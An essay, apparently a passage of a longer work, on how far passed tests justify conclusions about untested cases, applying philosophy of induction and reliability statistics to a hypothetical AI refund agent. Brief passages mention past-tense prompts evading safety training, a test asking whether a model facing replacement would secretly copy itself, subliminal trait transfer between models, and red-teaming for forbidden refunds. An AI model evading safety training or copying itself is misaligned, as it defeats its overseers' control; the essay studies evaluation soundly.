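Doctors had used aspirin for about 70 years before John Vane discovered in 1971 how it reduces pain and inflammation. They have prescribed lithium as a mood stabiliser for decades, though researchers still don't fully understand why it works. The philosopher Alex John London discusses both drugs in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), where he argues that doctors are often justified in using a treatment because careful trials show that it works, even if no one knows how. Medical theories are often incomplete or wrong, so a plausible explanation may be a worse guide than a good trial. He concludes that regulators should require evidence that an AI system is accurate and reliable at a specific task, and should not demand an explanation if that would make the system less accurate.

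In a randomised trial, researchers randomly choose which patients receive the treatment. This tends to make the groups alike in age, severity of illness and every other respect, including those nobody has thought of. If the treated group does better by more than chance would explain, the treatment is the likely cause. Researchers can draw this conclusion without knowing how the treatment works.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial shows why London distrusts plausible explanations. People who have many irregular heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die. Two drugs, encainide and flecainide, suppress those heartbeats, so doctors expected them to save lives. The trial compared the drugs with a placebo and found that they made death more likely. By the main report in 1991, 63 of the 755 patients taking the drugs had died, against 26 of the 743 taking the placebo.

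Other philosophers reply that doctors need to know about mechanisms as well. Federica Russo and Jon Williamson, in *Interpreting Causality in the Health Sciences* (2007), hold that establishing a cause in medicine normally requires evidence of a mechanism in addition to statistical evidence. Daniel Steel, in *Across the Boundaries* (2008), explains how knowing a mechanism can help researchers extrapolate from the cases they have studied to different ones. His examples include aflatoxin, a poison produced by mould, which readily causes liver cancer in rats but not in mice. Testing more rats and mice will not show which species is the better guide to humans, but comparing how the three species process the poison in the liver suggests that the rat is.

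The two sides disagree less than they seem to. London's argument is strongest when future patients resemble those in the trial, while Steel's concerns patients or species that differ from those already studied. Steel also relies less on mechanisms than the heart doctors did, because he uses them to decide which existing evidence is relevant, not to predict whether patients will live longer. His method still requires researchers to know where a difference in the mechanism would matter.

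### Which of these supports trained models have

The retailer has a clear advantage over Durand and Lesley because it can test the same agent it will use, at full scale, and so needs no law to relate small-scale results to full-scale ones. A trained model's weights also stay the same unless someone changes them, whereas wood changes shape, and one of the five propellers had lost some of its pitch by the end of the flight tests.

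The retailer could also run a randomised trial, in which each ticket is assigned by chance to the agent or to an employee, an auditor checks the refunds from both, and the retailer compares the error rates. As with aspirin, a good result would not depend on an explanation, and it would be most reliable for tickets like those in the trial.

Parameter variation is harder to transfer. The retailer could vary five features of a ticket, for example its language, how clearly it is written, how complete the order record is, the age of the order and the kind of complaint. With three languages and two values for each of the other features, it would have 48 kinds of ticket to test, the same as the number of propellers in the first series. The results would show where the agent is weak and whether some features cause problems only in combination.

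But the retailer would have little reason to interpolate between its tests. Results at pitch ratios of 0.7 and 0.9 help predict the result at 0.8, but the agent's failure rates on messages in Spanish and French don't determine its rate on messages in Catalan. The list of features may also be incomplete. Few people would have listed verb tense, for example, yet putting a request in the past tense can get around safety training. Some features, such as the size of the refund or the length of the message, do form a scale, but the retailer should still test some values in between before it assumes that the failure rate changes smoothly.

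It could also look for a correction like the 8% for propellers by comparing test results with audited results from trial use. A single correction would be useful only if the difference were similar for all kinds of ticket. If tests understated the failure rate by a factor of two for routine tickets and by a factor of 20 for disputes, a correction based on the average would be wrong once the share of disputes changed.

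A safety factor has no direct equivalent here, because no one can define a ticket that is 1.5 times as hard as the hardest one expected. The fixed limit on refunds partly serves the same purpose. If the payment software enforces it, the limit caps the loss on each payment, whatever causes the agent's mistake. But it does not protect against other kinds of failure, such as sending one customer another customer's address.

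Trained models most clearly lack the support that comes from long service with small changes. The agent could handle a million tickets in a year, but that record will be good evidence about its successor only if the successor behaves similarly. Engineers can compare two jet engines part by part and know a good deal about what each part does, but a developer who can list the changes to a model's training may not know which behaviours those changes affect. For example, the models trained to sound warm also made more errors.

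Researchers also cannot yet compare mechanisms as they did for aflatoxin. If they could show that the agent processes garbled messages the same way as clear ones, the retailer could use the agent's results on clear messages as evidence about garbled ones. For now, the retailer has to test garbled messages as well.

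## What licenses a conclusion about untested cases?

Engineers could interpolate between Durand's propeller tests because performance changes smoothly with blade shape, a fact about propellers that they had to discover. Some philosophers argue that all sound reasoning from tested to untested cases depends on particular facts like this one. If they are right, the retailer can draw justified conclusions about its refund agent without a general theory of model behaviour, but it has to find suitable facts about the agent, the tickets or how it ran its tests.

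### Bismuth and wax

The philosopher John Norton (2003), in *A Material Theory of Induction*, compares two arguments:

- Some samples of bismuth, a chemical element, melt at 271°C, so all samples of bismuth do.
- Some samples of wax melt at 91°C, so all samples of wax do.

Inferring that all samples of an element share a physical property found in some of them can be safe enough for chemistry textbooks, because samples of an element are generally alike in their physical properties. The same inference about wax is poor, because "wax" is a name for various mixtures of hydrocarbons. Norton concludes that facts about the subject matter justify inductive inferences, meaning inferences whose conclusions go beyond their premises. He thinks no universal rule, such as "some A are B, so all A are B", can justify them.

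A local warrant is a fact that makes it reasonable to infer from tested to untested cases of a particular kind. The inference can still be wrong. Some elements, such as sulphur, exist in several forms with different melting points, so a chemist who generalises about an element's melting point from a few samples takes a small risk.

A warrant for generalizing about one property may not cover another. Marie Curie could infer the crystal form of all radium chloride from the mere specks she had because, as Norton explains in *The Material Theory of Induction*, earlier work had shown that each crystalline substance generally has one characteristic form. She could not have inferred from the same specks that all samples of radium chloride are tiny. Similarly, a set of test tickets might justify the conclusion that the agent will be polite to future customers without justifying any conclusion about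 its refunds.

Norton's account has the practical advantage that people can investigate the particular fact they rely on, whereas someone who relies on a universal rule can only collect more cases and hope the rule is dependable. For example, if the retailer is relying on next month's tickets resembling last month's, it can compare tickets from several past months to see how much they change.

The obvious objection is that people also have to learn the warranting facts by induction. Those inferences need further facts to justify them, and so on. The philosophers Elliott Sober and Samir Okasha argue that this chain must end in observations too limited to support any broad conclusion. Norton (2013), in *A Material Dissolution of the Problem of Induction*, replies that the objection wrongly assumes that only simpler facts can support a given fact. In a mature science, the facts support one another,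 like the stones of an arch. Chemists believe that elements are uniform partly because of atomic physics, and physicists learned about atoms partly from chemistry. Scientists may also adopt a hypothesis provisionally, use it to justify an inference, and find support for it later.

This is a good reply for bismuth, because the science behind it is mature, but it is less reassuring about trained models. If the retailer assumes that an agent that handles clear messages well will also handle garbled ones, few other established facts bear on that assumption, so nothing else is likely to reveal the mistake if it is false. According to Norton, chemists before Lavoisier, in the eighteenth century, found it hard to know which properties all samples of a substance would share. AI developers are in a similar position with model behaviour, so they may do better to look for warrants outside the model,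 such as in how they chose the test tickets.

### From "it worked there" to "it will work here"

The philosopher Nancy Cartwright (2011), in *A philosopher’s view of the long road from RCTs to effectiveness*, argues that even a perfect randomised trial proves only that a treatment works somewhere. A decision-maker needs to know that it will work here. Cartwright (2012), in *Will This Policy Work for You?*, sets out the difference with an equation for the outcome $Y$ of a person $u$:

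$$Y(u) = a(u) + b(u)\,X(u) + W(u).$$

Here $X$ is the treatment, $b$ is how much the treatment changes the outcome for that person, and $a$ and $W$ cover everything else. If $X$ is 1 for treated people and 0 for the rest, an ideal trial measures the average of $b$ among its participants. But $b$ depends on what Cartwright calls support factors, the other things that must be present for the treatment to work. The trial doesn't show what these are or whether another place has them.

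Suppose an agent saves a shop's employees four minutes on each ticket with a complete order record and adds six minutes to each ticket with an incomplete one. In a shop where 90% of the records are complete, it saves an average of $0.9 \times 4 - 0.1 \times 6 = 3$ minutes per ticket. In a shop where only half are complete, it adds an average of one minute per ticket, so the second shop could wrongly expect to save time even if the trial in the first was flawless.

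Cartwright and Jeremy Hardie discuss a real example in an article for the London School of Economics (LSE, 2012). Smaller school classes succeeded in Tennessee, and California later tried to repeat that success. Smaller classes need more classrooms and more good teachers, and California's planners could not learn from Tennessee's results whether they would have enough of both.

Moving a programme to a new place can change what it does. A project in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu gave children extra food and taught mothers about nutrition, and malnutrition fell. Bangladesh copied the project, but after six years malnutrition was as common in areas with the project as in areas without it. Cartwright recounts the usual explanation, which is that many families gave the child's normal share to someone else, so the project's food replaced that share instead of adding to it. The lessons also often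 went to mothers who could not act on them, because men did the shopping and, in some households, the mother-in-law decided who ate what.

The meaning of "human review" of an AI system could change in the same way. An employee at one company may check each refund against the order, while an employee at another approves 300 refunds an hour without reading them. A report that the system was safe "with human review" at the first company would be little help to the second.

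Cartwright says that without some theory of what keeps things stable, induction is "entirely hit or miss". The knowledge she has in mind can be very local, so her point does not require a general theory. An evaluator learned about the mothers-in-law from anthropological studies of Bangladesh, not from a theory of nutrition. The retailer could likewise learn a good deal by asking its employees how often order records are incomplete.

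### Tests that could have failed

Even if untested cases resemble the tested ones, the tests may have been too easy. The philosopher Deborah Mayo (2024) argues that passing a test is evidence for a claim only to the extent that the claim would probably have failed if it were false. She calls this probability the severity of the test. Mayo (2004) applies the same idea to errors, arguing that failing to find an error is a good sign that it is absent if the test would very probably have found it if it were there.

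Severity depends on the claim as well as the test. Suppose the agent handles 1,000 clearly written tickets without a wrong refund. If it failed on 1 in 100 such tickets, the chance of this result would be $0.99^{1000} \approx 0.00004$. The test is therefore severe for the claim that the agent fails on fewer than 1 in 100 clear tickets. It has no severity for the claim that the agent can handle garbled tickets, because it didn't include any.

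How the testers chose the results they report also matters. An agent that fails on 1% of tickets has a 37% chance of getting through a batch of 100 without a failure. If the retailer runs up to five batches and reports only a clean one, it has a 90% chance of getting a clean batch to report.

Statisticians disagree about a less obvious case, in which testers report all their results but decide when to stop by looking at how the results are going. Some compare hypotheses using a Bayes factor,

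$$B_{10} = \frac{\Pr(x; H_1)}{\Pr(x; H_0)},$$

which is the probability of the data $x$ under one hypothesis divided by its probability under the other. The rule for stopping doesn't change this ratio. It can change how often testers reach a wrong conclusion, however, and Mayo (2025) argues that a test of hypotheses has to take such error rates into account. The retailer can avoid the dispute by fixing the number of test tickets in advance and keeping every result.

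Norton agrees that severe tests provide strong evidence, but he attributes their strength to facts about the case. If a lamp doesn't work, replacing the bulb is a good test of whether the old bulb had burnt out, because a new bulb is very unlikely to fix any other fault. People know this from experience with lamps, but they have much less experience of the ways a trained model can pass a test for the wrong reason, so they often can't tell how severe a test is for a claim about a new kind of case.

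### Trust in a record

Scientists who use large computer simulations also have to trust results they cannot check step by step. In *Grounds for Trust* (2018), Juan Durán and Nico Formanek argue that scientists may trust such results if the process that produced them is reliable, meaning that it gives correct results most of the time. They call this view computational reliabilism. They accept four kinds of evidence for reliability: checks on the software and its output, agreement between different models, a history of successes and failures, and expert judgement.

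Some of these kinds of evidence don't transfer well to a trained model. A programmer can check whether a weather simulation solves the equations meteorologists intended, but there are no intended equations to check the agent's weights against. The retailer would therefore have to rely more on the agent's record.

However, a record is always relative to a class of cases. Philosophers call this the generality problem, which Earl Conee and Richard Feldman used against reliabilist theories of knowledge in 1998. Suppose a customer writes in Catalan to dispute a charge for a broken lamp. The agent fails on 0.03% of all tickets and 1% of disputes, and it may have handled only four disputes in Catalan and got one wrong. The new ticket belongs to all three classes. The class of all tickets provides the most data, but its members resemble the new ticket least.

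Records alone don't show which class to use. On Norton's account, the retailer should choose a class whose members share whatever determines the agent's success. The 1% figure for all disputes is a fair estimate for those in Catalan if the language of a message makes no difference to the agent. Otherwise, the retailer needs more tickets in Catalan. Computational reliabilism therefore explains why a good record can justify trust in an opaque system, but the retailer still needs a local warrant for applying that record to the next case.

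### Random samples of real use

The best local warrant for a conclusion about a trained model is usually that the testers drew the test cases at random from actual use. Norton includes random sampling among his warranting facts. If each of last year's million tickets was equally likely to enter the test, probability theory limits how far the agent's failure rate on the sample is likely to be from its rate on all million. The retailer doesn't need to know how the agent works. It also doesn't need a list of the features that make tickets difficult, because garbled and bilingual tickets will tend to enter the sample in their true proportions. Cartwright also makes an exception for representative samples, though she warns that they are hard to get.

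The warrant covers only the tickets the retailer sampled from. Last year's customers were writing to human employees. Once customers know an AI agent is reading their messages, some may try tricks they would never have tried on an employee. The sample may also miss rare kinds of ticket. If a certain kind makes up one ticket in 10,000, a random sample of 1,000 has about a 90% chance of containing none.

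### Similar tasks, uneven results

When no random sample is available, deployers are likely to judge untested cases by their similarity to tested ones. That judgment depends partly on which tasks seem similar to people, and a model may not perform equally well on those tasks. An AI agent that handles refunds well may not handle exchanges well, even though an employee who is good at refunds would probably be good at exchanges too.

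*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua et al., 2023) reports an experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, some of whom used GPT-4, then a leading model. On 18 tasks that included inventing and marketing a new product, the consultants with AI worked faster and produced better work than those without it. But when the task was to advise a company using a spreadsheet and interview notes, the consultants with AI were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the correct answer.

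The experimenters chose that task to lie beyond GPT-4's abilities, so the result does not show how often similar-looking tasks give such different results. The experiment also measured consultants using the model, and some of them may have trusted it too much. Current models are far more capable, but their performance is still uneven. Bengio and colleagues reported in early 2026 that leading systems could reach gold-medal standard on International Mathematical Olympiad questions while failing at some seemingly simple tasks.

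A model's answer about a hypothetical situation may also be a poor guide to what it would do in that situation. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, criticise tests that rely on such answers. In their example, a questionnaire tells a language model that a new version will replace it tomorrow and asks whether it would secretly copy itself. A working agent in that position would instead receive a mix of lunch plans, a fire-safety document and an email about a new model. It would have to work out for itself what was about to happen, and would have tools to act with. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young acknowledge that their evidence is preliminary and that it is still an open question whether questionnaire answers carry over to agents' behaviour.

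This gives the retailer reason to doubt that a model's answer to "Would you give a refund without a receipt?" shows what the agent will do when the missing receipt is one blank field in a long order record. The similarity between the two tasks would better support that conclusion if someone had measured how closely results on one task track results on the other.

### Shared training and known mechanisms

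Some models are related more definitely, because developers trained them from the same original model. *Subliminal Learning* (2025), by Cloud, Le and colleagues, provides evidence that this relationship matters. The researchers gave a model a preference for owls and had it write lists of numbers. They then trained a copy of the same original model on the lists, and the copy came to prefer owls too, although the lists never mentioned owls. The effect generally disappeared when the two models came from different originals.

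Shared training is therefore a good reason to check a model for weaknesses found in a related one. It is a weaker reason to conclude that a model is safe because a related one is, as the models trained to sound warm show.

Partial knowledge of a mechanism can justify broader conclusions, especially about what a system cannot do. Suppose the retailer's software passes only the ten latest messages in a conversation to the model. If an employee promised a refund in an earlier message and nobody mentioned it again, the agent will have no information about the promise, whatever the language or product. The retailer can be confident of this without testing any such conversations because, as with the refund limit, it depends on ordinary software that engineers can read. Findings about a model's weights rarely justify such firm conclusions, since a model may contain the right information and still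 give the wrong answer.

### Findings that have lasted

Some findings about neural networks have lasted through great changes in the technology, which is also a reason for optimism. In 2013, researchers discovered that a network could misidentify a picture after changes too small for people to notice. Networks have since become much larger, and developers design and train them differently, but this weakness has persisted. The main partial remedy is still to train networks on such altered inputs. Another lasting finding is that networks already trained on large and varied data need fewer examples to learn a new task.

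Optimists add that a capable network usually responds to unfamiliar inputs in one of a few sensible ways. If the refund policy doesn't mention gift cards, for instance, the agent might treat a gift card like cash or pass the ticket to an employee, but it is unlikely to pick an amount at random.

Biology offers some encouragement. In the mid-twentieth century, a group of biologists studied viruses that infect bacteria, and some of their discoveries also applied to much more complex organisms. Common ancestry helps explain this, and neural networks have no equivalent. But many biologists at the time knew about common ancestry and still doubted that such simple organisms could teach them much about complex ones. Researchers may similarly discover only later why some findings about neural networks generalise so well.

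However, the lasting findings are mostly general tendencies, and the retailer needs a failure rate. It can reasonably expect that some cleverly altered messages will fool any agent it buys, but it can't estimate from this how many wrong refunds will result. Treating a gift card like cash is a sensible guess but may still break the retailer's rules. The argument is more useful for designing tests. If the agent is likely to choose among three interpretations of a policy, a tester can write tickets for which each interpretation leads to a different refund and see which one the agent follows.

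### Choosing what to vary

Andrews (2025), in *The Immortal Science of ML*, criticises the belief, held by some scientists, that machine learning can find patterns in data without any theory. Andrews argues that theory enters when researchers define a problem, collect and select data, design and train a model, and evaluate the result. Researchers who ignore their assumptions may mistake a quirk of the data for a discovery. A similar criticism may apply to the retailer if it hopes to avoid theory by relying entirely on tests.

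The same objection applies to testing an AI system. When the retailer varies the language, clarity and age of its test tickets, it assumes that these features matter more than others. Random sampling relies less on such assumptions, but someone still has to decide which months to sample from and what counts as a wrong refund.

The objection is correct, but it doesn't show that the retailer needs a general theory of model behaviour. Andrews uses "theory" broadly, to include any prior knowledge or concept of the subject. An experienced employee who knows that disputes are harder than routine tickets has some theory in this sense, but cannot use it to calculate the agent's failure rate. The objection means that a test report should state why the testers chose their cases and what they left out.

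The retailer can also check its choice of features by combining a planned set of tickets with a random sample. If several failures in the random sample involve gift cards and the planned tests didn't vary the payment method, the retailer can add payment method to those tests. A random sample of last year's tickets will not reveal failures involving a payment method that the retailer introduces next year.

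## How much can a run of passed tests show?

With a random sample of real tickets, the retailer can calculate what a clean test result shows. Suppose the agent's failure rate is $p$ and the retailer draws $n$ tickets at random from actual use. If the results are independent, meaning that a failure on one ticket makes a failure on another no more or less likely, the agent has a chance of $(1-p)^n$ of handling all $n$ correctly. The higher the failure rate, the less likely a long clean run becomes. By convention, statisticians rule out any $p$ that would give the clean run less than a 5% chance, and the highest rate that remains follows from

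$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

By the rule of three, after 3,000 tickets without a failure, the retailer can say with 95% confidence that the agent's failure rate is at most 0.1%, or 1,000 wrong refunds a year.

The bound is a worst case, not an estimate of the agent's failure rate. An agent with a failure rate of 0.03%, as in the earlier example, has about a 41% chance of handling 3,000 tickets without a mistake, and a perfect agent is certain to do so, so a run without mistakes doesn't show which of the two the retailer has. "95% confidence" doesn't mean a 95% probability that this agent's rate is below 0.1%, because that probability also depends on what the retailer knew before the test.

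Stricter limits need proportionally more tickets:

| Failure rate to rule out | Wrong refunds a year at that rate | Tickets needed with no failures | Tickets needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,700 |
| 0.01% | 100 | 30,000 | 47,000 |
| 0.001% | 10 | 300,000 | 470,000 |

The last column uses the same calculation, but with the chance of at most one failure. The table also assumes that someone checks every refund and notices every mistake. If the checker misses one wrong refund in five, 3,000 tickets with no mistakes found provide only as much evidence as 2,400 would with a perfect checker, and the bound rises to 0.125%.

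### Tickets that resemble each other

Testers often stretch a small collection of cases by rewording them. Suppose the retailer draws only 300 real tickets and uses each as a template for ten test tickets. If the agent misunderstands one version of a complaint about a gift card, it will probably misunderstand some of the others, so the 3,000 results contain less information than 3,000 independent ones. Survey statisticians estimate the loss with the design effect,

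$$\text{DEFF} = 1 + (m-1)\rho, \qquad n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{\text{DEFF}},$$

where $m$ is the number of tickets per template and $\rho$ is the correlation between results from the same template. The correlation is 0 if the results are unrelated and 1 if they are always the same. With $m = 10$ and $\rho = 0.5$, the design effect is 5.5 and the effective sample is about 545 tickets. The rule of three then gives a bound of about 0.55%, or 5,500 wrong refunds a year.

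That figure is rough. Kaur, who recommends the correction for tests of AI models, acknowledges that the design effect describes the variance of an average and only approximates the chance of seeing no failures. A fuller model, in which the failure rate varies between templates according to a beta distribution, gives a bound of about 0.34% with the same correlation. Whatever the pattern of failures, the bound should lie between 0.1%, the figure for 3,000 independent tickets, and 1%, the figure for 300.

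A published result can also leave out what readers need to make this correction. Kaur cites Anthropic's tests of Claude 2, an older model, on 328 prompts. Four of the prompts produced a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal, which puts the share of such prompts between 0.33% and 3.09%, with 95% confidence. But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt and did not report how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful. That count matters more for deployment because users receive individual responses.

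Failures can also come in bursts, for example if the order database returns wrong prices until someone repairs it. Salako and Zhao (2022) allow for this in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* by adding a second unknown, the probability that a run fails when the run before it failed. In a simple model with that probability set to one half, 3,000 consecutive clean tickets give a bound on the failure rate of about 0.2% instead of 0.1%. The bound is higher because the same number of failures falls into fewer bursts, so a test is more likely to miss them all.

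### Starting from ignorance

A manager may be less interested in a bound than in the chance that the agent will get through next month without a wrong refund. Bayesian statistics can provide this by treating $p$ itself as uncertain. The manager starts with a prior, a probability distribution that describes beliefs about $p$ before the test, and updates it with the results. A manager with no idea how good the agent is might treat all values of $p$ between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After $n$ clean tickets, the chance that the next $m$ will also be clean is then

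$$\frac{\int_0^1 (1-p)^{n+m}\,dp}{\int_0^1 (1-p)^{n}\,dp} = \frac{n+1}{n+m+1}.$$

After handling 3,000 tickets without a failure, the agent has only about an even chance of handling the next 3,000 without one. Its chance of handling a year's one million tickets without a failure is about 0.3%.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, derived the corresponding result for software that runs continuously. If the software has run for a time $t_0$ without failing, and the observer knew nothing about its reliability beforehand, the chance that it will run for a further time $t$ without failing is $t_0/(t_0+t)$, which is one half when $t = t_0$. They had in mind requirements such as the one for airliners, which allows fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. An observer relying on testing alone would have to watch the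 software run for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years, without failure before giving it even a 50% chance of running for another billion.

Statisticians can object that ignorance can be represented in more than one way. Another common prior gives more weight to very low failure rates. Under that prior, the agent's chance of a second clean run of 3,000 rises from 50% to about 71%, but its chance of a clean year is still only about 5%. Littlewood and Strigini expected such objections and replied that none of them could close a gap of several orders of magnitude.

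Correcting each failure as it appears usually improves a system, but the gains get smaller. Littlewood and Strigini give figures for a military-style command and control system. After 40 failures and 6,380 units of running time, the estimated average time to the next failure was 289 units. After 130 failures and 74,364 units, it was 1,054. Total running time had increased nearly twelvefold, but the estimated time to the next failure had increased less than fourfold. Testing first finds the faults that cause frequent failures, and those that remain may cause failures only very rarely. In data on some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

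A correction can also introduce a new fault. If the retailer rewrites the agent's instructions after a wrong refund, it can't assume that the agent would still handle the earlier clean tickets correctly. Littlewood and Strigini conclude that only a long failure-free run after the change can provide high confidence in a safety-critical program.

### What prior evidence adds

People usually know something about a system before they test it, and a strong prior can make a short test much more persuasive. But someone has to justify that prior. Littlewood and Strigini consider software that needs a 50% chance of running for a million hours without failure, but that testers can run for only a thousand hours. To conclude from a passed test that the software meets this requirement, the testers would essentially have to believe that it did before they began.

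A developer's record can support such a belief, but only to a limited extent. If all of a developer's last $n$ products met their reliability target, an observer who started in ignorance should give the next one a chance of $(n+1)/(n+2)$ of meeting it. After eight successes, that chance is 90%. This calculation applies only if the new product is similar enough to the old ones to be grouped with them.

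With few or no failures in the data, a convenient choice of prior can largely determine the conclusion. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) says this risks "dangerously unsound reasoning" and proposes a method called conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only a limited belief, such as "I am 80% confident that the failure rate is at most 0.01%". Many priors fit that statement, and the method uses the one that gives the least favourable conclusion.

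In the simplest case, one can find that prior by hand. Let $b$ be the failure rate that the retailer wants to rule out (0.1%), $\varepsilon$ a lower rate (0.01%), and $\theta$ the retailer's confidence before the test that $p$ is at most $\varepsilon$. The least favourable prior puts all of $\theta$ at exactly $\varepsilon$, because a clean run is less likely there than at any lower rate. It puts the remaining $1-\theta$ just above $b$, because of all the unacceptable rates this one is the most likely to produce a clean run. After $n$ clean tickets, the retailer's confidence that $p$ is at most $b$ should then be at least

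$$\frac{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n}{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n + (1-\theta)(1-b)^n}.$$

A retailer that starts with $\theta = 80\%$ needs about 1,730 clean tickets to reach 95% confidence, compared with 3,270 if it starts with 50% and 5,710 if it starts with 10%. Good prior evidence can therefore greatly reduce the testing needed, but a retailer with weak prior evidence needs more clean tickets than under the rule of three.

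The belief must also be about a rate clearly below the one to be ruled out. If the retailer is 80% confident only that the rate is at most 0.1%, the least favourable prior puts 80% of the probability on a rate of 0.1% and 20% on a rate just above it. No number of clean tickets can distinguish two almost equal rates, so the retailer's confidence stays at 80%.

Engineers first developed the method for conventional safety-critical software, such as nuclear protection systems, and assumed that the software passed every test. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) uses a more general form that allows some failures, because AI systems fail in operation. The method still relies on the assessor's 80% without verifying it, but it makes the figure explicit so that others can challenge it.

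A modest amount of evidence can also support a limited prediction. Even if we start with no knowledge of the failure rate, 3,000 clean tickets give a 95% chance that the next 150 or so will be clean. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a similar approach for driverless cars, called confidence bootstrapping. The developer deploys in stages and uses conservative Bayesian inference to predict safe operation over a limited period. Safe driving in one stage then supports a stronger prediction for the next.

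### Driverless cars

Driverless cars are a rare case in which people have collected something close to the amount of evidence that these formulas demand. In 2016 Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, calculated how far such cars would have to drive to show that they cause no more deaths than human drivers. The death rate in the United States was 1.09 per 100 million miles. Treating each mile as a test,

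$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1 - 1.09\times 10^{-8})} \approx 275 \text{ million miles}$$

without a single death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years. To estimate a death rate of that size to within 20%, the cars would have to drive 8.8 billion miles, because the estimate requires about 96 deaths. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe in this respect by test driving before release.

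The calculation assumes that the car and how people use it stay the same, and that distance driven is the only evidence. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Jones (2025) quotes an email in which Lorenzo Strigini, who co-wrote the 1993 paper, defends the argument and states these conditions.

By the end of June 2026, Waymo, which runs the largest driverless taxi service in the United States, had logged 271.3 million miles without a human driver. This is almost exactly Kalra and Paddock's distance, but those miles included fatal crashes. L.A. Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026) lists three fatal crashes involving Waymo cars, two of them before the end of June. Waymo did not appear to be at fault in any of the three. If the two earlier crashes both count as failures, with one death each, the required distance rises to about 580 million miles. Waymo says it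 has not driven enough to draw statistical conclusions about deaths. It has also changed its software along the way, so the miles were not all driven by the same system.

The evidence about injuries is much stronger because injuries are more common. By Waymo's figures, its cars were in three crashes that killed or seriously injured someone, while human drivers covering the same distance in the same areas would have been in about 58. Chance could not plausibly explain such a difference.

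An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, examined about 50 million driverless miles up to the end of 2024 and also found a large difference. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (IIHS, 2026) reports that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes of the kind people normally report to the police, and 81% fewer crashes with injuries. The researchers had to decide which crashes to count because companies must report much smaller incidents than human drivers do. Of 736 relevant reports from all the companies, they judged that only 22% described a crash that a person would probably have reported.

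The comparison with human drivers also depends on where the cars drive. Jacobs's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* reports that half of Waymo's crashes happened on streets with speed limits under 25 miles per hour, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. Waymo adjusts its comparison for location within each city but excludes freeways because it has driven too little on them. Sataua's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026) reports that Waymo paused driverless freeway rides across the country in November 2026, after repeated incidents in construction zones led California regulators to step in. Waymo's record on city streets had provided no upper bound on the failure rate in those zones.

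### What a clean result can distinguish

Instead of a bound, one can calculate how far a test result should shift opinion between two possible failure rates. The Bayes factor described earlier does this, and for two fixed rates statisticians call it the likelihood ratio. With the higher rate on top, its value for $n$ clean tests is

$$\Lambda = \left(\frac{1-p_{\text{high}}}{1-p_{\text{low}}}\right)^n.$$

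A ratio of 1 means that the result is no evidence either way, and a ratio close to 0 strongly favours the lower rate.

Kaur, in a single-author preprint, applied this to AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests. If a model responds harmfully to either 0.1% or 0.05% of such requests, 520 harmless responses give a ratio of 0.77. Someone who thought the two rates equally likely should now give the higher one a probability of about 44%, down from 50%. The evidence would still be weak if Kaur had compared the 0.1% rate with a rate of zero, because the ratio would be 0.59.

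The same test is much more useful for common failures. If the rates in question are 1% and 0.5%, 458 clean responses give a likelihood ratio of 0.1, which cuts the odds of the higher rate relative to the lower tenfold. Kaur therefore rejects the view that safety benchmarks are close to worthless. A developer can work out in advance which claims a benchmark of a given size could support.

Kaur uses the term "evidential ceiling" for the greatest shift that one result could produce on a fixed budget. With a budget of 100,000 prompts and two candidate failure rates, one half the other, a clean result cannot halve the odds of the higher rate if that rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000. Kaur says that developers in such cases should look for other kinds of evidence instead of asking for larger benchmarks. The mathematics is correct and, as Kaur acknowledges, elementary.

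Kaur concludes that, with 520 prompts, a clean result is stronger evidence than a single harmful response when the higher of the two rates being compared is above about 0.13%. When the choice is between 1% and 0.5%, both results favour the lower rate, and the clean result favours it more strongly. Even a single harmful response favours 0.5%, because a model with a 1% rate would be expected to produce about five. Kaur's conclusion is therefore easy to misread as saying that good news can outweigh bad news, when in this case both results are good news.

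Comparing two systems takes more tests than putting a limit on one system's failure rate. Kaur calculates that a developer needs about 3,700 prompts for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting that a new version has halved a failure rate of 1%. The retailer could therefore have enough tickets to show that each of two agents fails on less than 1% of them, but too few to tell which agent is better.

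### Procedures that separate good systems from bad

Red-teaming can provide more evidence per attempt than a random sample, because skilled testers look for failures where they expect them. Suppose the retailer hires a team to trick the agent into paying forbidden refunds. What a failed attack shows depends on two probabilities: $q_1$, the chance that the team would succeed against an agent with an unacceptable weakness, and $q_0$, the chance that it would succeed against an acceptable one. If the team fails, the likelihood ratio is

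$$\Lambda = \frac{1-q_1}{1-q_0}.$$

If the team would succeed against 90% of unacceptable agents ($q_1$) and 10% of acceptable ones ($q_0$), the ratio is $0.1/0.9$, so one failed campaign makes the unacceptable agent nine times less likely relative to the acceptable one. With a fixed set of prompts, it would take about 4,400 clean responses to favour a failure rate of 0.05% over 0.1% for the agent as strongly. But if the team would also succeed against 85% of acceptable agents, the ratio is $0.1/0.15$, a factor of only 1.5. If it would succeed equally often against both, a failed campaign provides no evidence about which kind of agent it tested.

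This is why Kaur considers the attack success rate, which testers usually report, a poor measure of a test. A team with a 90% success rate may be very good at finding dangerous weaknesses, or may use methods so extreme that almost any agent would fail. Success is also weak evidence in the second case, though it still proves that the agent can fail in that way.

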